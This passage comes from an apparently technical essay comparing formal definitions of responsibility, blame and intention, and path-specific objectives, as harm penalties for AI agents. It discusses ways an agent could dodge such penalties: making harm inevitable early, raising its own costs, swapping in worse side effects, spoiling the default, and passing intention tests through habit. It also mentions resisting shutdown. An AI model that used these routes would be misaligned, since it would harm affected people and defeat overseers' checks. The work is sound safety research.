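| As the officer, stays on the bank while the soldier drowns | Yes | No | Yes |

Contributive responsibility covers all four harms to Bob, including the simultaneous attack, for which every measure of harm gave zero. It covers preemption because Parker and colleagues treat every plan of the other agents as possible. Eve might have left Bob alone, so his loss was not inevitable. The result would change if the model represented the threat as part of the environment. For example, if a flood were certain to wash away the clubs and the agent stole them first, nobody would be responsible for Bob's loss under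 this definition.

In the last row, a penalty for active or contributive responsibility gives the officer a reason to attempt a hopeless rescue, as the definition by Beckers and colleagues did. If he stays on the bank, he guarantees that the soldier dies. If he swims out, the soldier's death depends on the first sharpshooter, who could in principle hold fire but certainly won't, so the officer is not responsible in any of the three senses. A penalty for passive responsibility avoids this problem, but it misses three of the four harms to Bob.

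### Withholding treatment and paying Bob back

When only one agent acts, the three kinds of responsibility coincide. The agent is responsible for every death that another of its plans would have prevented. Suppose the penalty is λ times the share of patients who die in this way. (Parker and colleagues do not use probabilities, so this is an extension of their model.)

If only treatment 2 is in stock, giving it makes the agent responsible for the deaths of the 10% of patients who would have recovered untreated, while withholding it makes the agent responsible for the deaths of the 40% whom the drug would have saved. Treating scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and withholding scores 0.5 − 0.4λ, so the agent treats its patients at any λ. It cannot avoid the penalty for withholding the drug by throwing it away first, because the alternatives include plans in which it keeps the drug.

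However, when both drugs are in stock, the two treatments tie at 16% under this penalty, as they do under the but-for test, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that kills nobody.

Whether repayment cancels a theft depends on how the designer words the outcome. Parker and colleagues describe outcomes in temporal logic, which can express both "Bob has less than $10 at the end" and "Bob has less than $10 at some point". An agent that steals $5 from Bob and returns it is responsible for the second outcome but not the first. Under the second wording, though, taking Bob's other $5 adds nothing to the penalty, because the outcome has already happened once the agent takes the first $5.

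### Making harm inevitable early

An agent is not responsible for a harm that was inevitable, so it might try to make a harm inevitable before profiting from it. In the case of Bob's crop, the agent shuts the sluice in the first week and takes the short cut across the dry field in the second. The agent gains nothing by this if a single plan covers both weeks, because it could have left the sluice open and kept to the road. The loss was therefore avoidable from the starting state, and the agent is responsible for it.

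The trick works if the agent makes a new plan each week. The first plan ends with the crop still standing, so there is no loss the agent could be responsible for. The second plan starts from a dry field, where no combination of plans can save the crop, so the agent crosses it without a penalty. Restarting the plan has the same effect as restarting the default. To prevent this, the designer must keep the original starting state for as long as the agent's actions can have consequences.

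### Responsibility in advance, and excuses

Parker and colleagues propose that agents use responsibility to choose among plans before they know what the others will do, rather than subtract it from a reward. An agent "anticipates" responsibility under a plan if it would be responsible for at least one combination of starting state and the others' plans. They prove in their 2023 paper that if no agent anticipates passive responsibility for missing a shared goal under its chosen plan, the group achieves the goal whenever that is possible. This holds even if the agents cannot communicate and none of them could guarantee success alone.

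For an agent that plans this way, contributive responsibility adds nothing to passive responsibility. A man who intends to help push the car off the cliff must consider that exactly one other man may push. In that case he could prevent the fall by not pushing, so he already anticipates passive responsibility.

The rule can also stop an agent from acting at all. At the junction, a car might hit the other car whether it drives on at once or waits one step first. The only two-step plan that rules out a collision is to wait both times. A car that avoids any possible responsibility for a collision therefore never crosses, although it is then actively responsible for not crossing.

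The 2024 paper considers agents with several values that may conflict. Its main example is Anna, a robot that cleans a shopping centre, and a customer, Ben, can help or hinder her. In one case, Anna has two strategies, one of which will complete two tasks and the other none. Which one succeeds depends on what Ben does, and Anna cannot know that in advance, so someone may later accuse her of choosing badly whichever she picks.

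Parker and colleagues allow her a "weak excuse" if Ben might have done something that would have made her strategy better than the one the accuser proposes. They also consider a "strong excuse", which requires that her strategy could have won by at least as wide a margin. With three strategies, strong excuses can imply that the first is preferable to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so they focus on weak excuses.

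They prove that choosing a strategy to minimise passive responsibility is the same as choosing one to minimise regret, the largest shortfall from the best result the agent could have had. They also prove that minimising responsibility without an excuse means choosing a strategy that no other strategy dominates, where one strategy dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better.

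If a designer penalised only inexcusable responsibility, inaction would become attractive again. If the patient's unknown condition is treated as another player's move, an agent that withholds treatment 2 from someone who needed it has the excuse that she might have been robust and allergic, in which case the drug would have killed her. This excuse is valid however unlikely that condition was. The same reasoning would excuse an agent that refused to give a vaccine because it killed one person for every million it saved.

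Using multiple values also brings back a limited form of offsetting. Parker and colleagues rank values by importance and, within each rank, subtract the number violated from the number satisfied. If an unbroken vase and a present for Bob have the same rank, a robot that breaks the vase and leaves a present scores the same as one that does neither. But an accuser can compare it with a robot that leaves the present without breaking the vase, which scores higher. Offsetting therefore works only when the agent could not have provided the benefit without the harm.

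### Blame, costs and backups

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blame on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculate how much more likely the agent's action a made a bad outcome than an alternative a′ would have, and reduce the result if a′ would have cost the agent more:

max(0, P(outcome | a) − P(outcome | a′)) × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N.

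Here c is the cost of an action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The agent's degree of blame is the highest value over all alternatives. A man who could have saved someone only by giving up his own life may bear little blame for doing nothing.

If only treatment 2 is in stock and cost is ignored, withholding it has a blame of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and giving it has none. But an agent can reduce its blame for avoiding a task by first raising its own cost of doing it. With N = 1, adding 0.5 to the cost of giving the drug halves the blame for withholding it, unless the designer judges the decisions to raise the cost and withhold the drug together. The measure also cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, because it uses only the probability of death under each.

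Backup causes of the same harm also remain a problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss Jones, who poisons Smith. If he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones has zero blame for the death, although he intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and point out that such certainty is rare. However, it gives an agent under a penalty a reason to look for victims whose enemies would reliably bring about the same harm anyway.

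Groups create a similar gap. If every fisherman in a fleet expects the others to overfish, each bears little blame for the collapse of the fish stock. The fleet would have a degree of blame close to 1 if treated as a single agent, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide that blame among its members.

### Intention as the reason for acting

The same paper defines intention by what the agent would do if an effect came about without its help. The agent acted to affect an outcome if another action would be at least as good for the agent once that outcome was fixed at the value the agent's chosen action would give it.

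For example, Louis plants a bomb at a restaurant table to kill Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Sibella is having lunch with Rufus. Louis intends to kill Rufus, because he would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway. He would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway, so he does not intend her death. If Louis wanted both of them dead, knowing that one would die anyway might not make him give up his plan. The definition therefore counts as intended the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway.

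Whether an effect counts as intended depends on which alternatives the designer includes. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is having no job, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job that pays the same. The set of alternatives therefore plays much the same role as a default.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) refines the definition so that it identifies specific outcomes in specific circumstances. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good, provided that it was also guaranteed to produce that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were guaranteed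 the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

Necessary steps towards a goal also count as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to stay on. Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore cannot intend something it believes it has no power to change. The earlier definition lacks this property. If a video service earns most when a user falls asleep with the app running, the earlier definition counts that viewing time as intended even if the service cannot influence the user's sleep.

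### A penalty on intended harm

To penalise intended harm, the designer has to test for intention using the task reward alone. If the test also included the penalty, the designer would need to know the penalty before calculating it.

A penalty on intended harm covers harm the agent plans to delegate. The agent pays Eve 0.1 to steal clubs worth 0.5 to it. If Eve were certain to bring it the clubs without being paid, the agent would keep its money and score 0.5 instead of 0.4. It therefore intends the robbery, even though Eve carries it out.

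The agent does not intend any of the deaths from treatment 2, so it can treat patients without a penalty and no longer has an incentive to do nothing. But for the same reason, the penalty does not distinguish treatment 2 from treatment 1. It does not protect Bob's crop either. The agent crosses the field to save time, and would do so even if the crop were certain to die anyway, because the road would still be longer. Destroying the crop is a side effect, so the agent takes the short cut at any λ and has no need to shut the sluice.

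An agent penalised only for harm it intends can replace that harm with a worse side effect. Suppose it earns 1 if Bob fails to bid at an auction. It can steal the $5 he would have bid, or lock him in a room with a leaking heater that will kill him. The theft incurs a penalty of 5λ because it is a means to the agent's goal. Locking Bob in achieves the goal by keeping him away from the auction, so his death is a side effect and isn't penalised. If the penalty covers only lost money and lost lives, and not the confinement itself, the agent locks him in at any λ above zero.

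This substitution requires a model with separate variables for Bob's absence and his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that intention also depends on the choice of variables in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. Whoever diverts the trolley intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, but intends the death if a single variable stands for both.

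Suppose the agent steals $5 from Bob and prompts Eve to repay him. Whether this offsetting avoids a penalty on intended harm depends on whether the designer treats the theft and the repayment as separate outcomes. The agent intends to take Bob's money even if he is repaid, so a penalty on each intended loss would count the $5, while a penalty on Bob's final balance would not. Neither penalty would count Eve's loss, because it is a side effect.

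An agent can also defeat the 2018 definition by having a duplicate plan. If the alternatives include every other action and the agent has two equally good ways to rob Bob, it has no reason to prefer either robbery even before any outcome is fixed. The smallest set of outcomes that removes such a preference is then empty, so under this definition the agent intends nothing. Restricting the alternatives to leaving Bob alone solves this. The definition by Ward and colleagues avoids the problem because its test has to succeed against only one alternative.

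### Using intention to detect a spoiled default

Intention may be more useful for detecting when an agent dodges a penalty than as the basis for one. Suppose an agent trained on an ordinary counterfactual harm penalty shuts Bob's sluice before crossing his field. Under its full objective, killing the crop is a means of lowering the penalty, so the agent intends to kill the crop.

Ward and colleagues give a test for intention that relies only on behaviour. The tester guarantees the outcome the agent is suspected of intending and checks whether the agent acts differently. Here, the tester would place the agent beside a field where the crop is already dying. If the agent no longer shuts the sluice, this is evidence that it shut the sluice to kill the crop.

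The same test distinguishes two agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It still headed for the end when researchers placed the coin in front of it, so collecting the coin was not its intention. The other agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end once it was guaranteed the coin.

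Ward and colleagues also try the test on GPT-4, with less certain results. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model discussed the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may instead have changed what the model recognised in the text, or which of its goals took priority.

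None of these systems was trained against the test, and an agent that was could easily pass it. If shutting the sluice doesn't reduce its utility, the agent can learn to shut it every time, even when the crop is already dying. It then behaves the same way when the tester guarantees the outcome, so the test detects no intention. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and departs from its alternative policy only when doing so strictly increases its utility. An agent that shuts the sluice out of habit breaks the second condition, so the proof does not cover it.

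### Rewards that ignore a protected variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the reward so that the agent has nothing to gain from a particular kind of influence. They start with a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which an agent could easily manipulate and for which a designer would struggle to write a good reward. Call it Z. The agent's score for an action a is the reward it would receive if Z took the value it would have had under a default action ā:

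score(a) = U(a, Z under ā).

This applies the technique used in path-specific harm to the whole reward. The agent's action can still change Z, but that change does not affect the agent's reward. To estimate what Z would have been, the designer can simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how Z normally changes, or keep Z at its present value.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so the short path is worth nothing to it and it takes the long one.

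If the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushed him in by accident. It then took the short path and earned an average of 1.43. On a separate score that deducted 11 for each push, it got 0.9, compared with 1 for the path-specific agent without random actions and −1 for the ordinary agent.

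A designer can prevent both robberies by protecting the right variable. If that variable is who holds the clubs, the agent's reward is calculated as if Bob still held them in the delegation case and as if Eve held them in the preemption case, so the agent gains nothing by hiring Eve or by robbing Bob before she does. If Bob's bank balance is protected, stealing from it earns the agent nothing, so the agent has no theft to offset.

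Choosing the wrong variable to protect encourages inaction. If the designer protects the patient's health, the agent scores treatment 2 as if the patient had received no treatment. Giving the drug and withholding it then both score 0.5, so the agent withholds the drug if it costs anything.

Removing the incentive also does not address side effects, and neither does penalising intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, and Farquhar and colleagues cut exactly these paths. Damaging Bob's crop does not help the agent to cross the field, so there is no such path to cut, and the short cut remains as attractive as before.

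### Protecting the default

The technique seems better suited to the default itself, because an agent that spoils the default does so to lower its penalty. Suppose again that the short cut earns 1, Bob's crop is worth 10 and λ = 1, and that shutting the sluice also saves the agent 0.1 in water charges. The table shows the agent's total score over the two weeks under three versions of the objective, assuming it plans both weeks from the start.

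| What the objective protects | Cross the field | Shut the sluice and cross | Shut the sluice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with a stepwise default and immediate outcomes | −9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| The state of the crop before any crossing | −9 | −8.9 | 0.1 |
| Only the default's copy of the crop | −9 | −8.9 | −9.9 |

Leaving the sluice open and keeping to the road scores zero in every row. In the first row, the agent kills the crop so that it can cross. In the second, it no longer has that reason, because the objective is calculated as if the crop stays healthy whatever the agent does. But this also leaves the crop's actual death out of the score, so the agent shuts the sluice to save 0.1 and Bob loses 10.

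The agent can then profit from the damage. Farquhar and colleagues estimate the natural value of the delicate variable from the current state at each decision, so their agent uses the short path once the person is in the river. When the second week begins, the field is dry, and the agent crosses it for a further reward of 1. The agent did not shut the sluice in order to cross, but Bob is no better off than if it had.

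The approach in the third row avoids this because it protects only the crop in the default and still counts what happens to the real crop. This amounts to using a default fixed at the start, which has drawbacks over long periods.

### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may change something it has no incentive to change. Their method is safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to do damage. An example can show that a variable is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

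Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment shows the problem in a simulated service that recommends articles, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users become more loyal to the service when they click on an article, and more interested in whatever topics they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as legitimate to influence. They trained the recommenders for 2,000 steps and repeated the experiment 100 times.

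All three ways of estimating the natural preferences made users' tastes drift more slowly than ordinary training did. They lost little accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Even a recommender that chose articles at random still changed tastes somewhat, because in this simulation seeing a topic is enough to increase interest in it. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it changes their tastes faster, whether or not it gains from doing so.

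Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman identified a related problem, which Farquhar and colleagues discuss. If a protected variable carries information about the agent's reward, the agent may influence it systematically even after the designer has removed the incentive to do so. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, the articles that most interest a user, given his present views, also happen to radicalise him. An agent that ignores any change in his views would still recommend them.

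The problem can also arise from how the agent learns. Suppose an agent estimates its penalty from records in which shutting the sluice always dries the soil and lowers the value of the crop. A model could predict the penalty equally well from the dry soil or from the crop. If it relies on the soil, it will still predict a low penalty for crossing a dry field when the crop is fixed at its default value, so the agent will shut the sluice as before. To learn that the penalty depends on the crop, the model would need examples of dry soil with a healthy crop, which the records don't contain.

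Experiments also cannot fully settle what the protected variable would have been. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify path-specific effects in these models without further assumptions. A designer can make these assumptions true in a simulator, but in a hospital they are as hard to check as the correlation between a patient's outcomes under two drugs.
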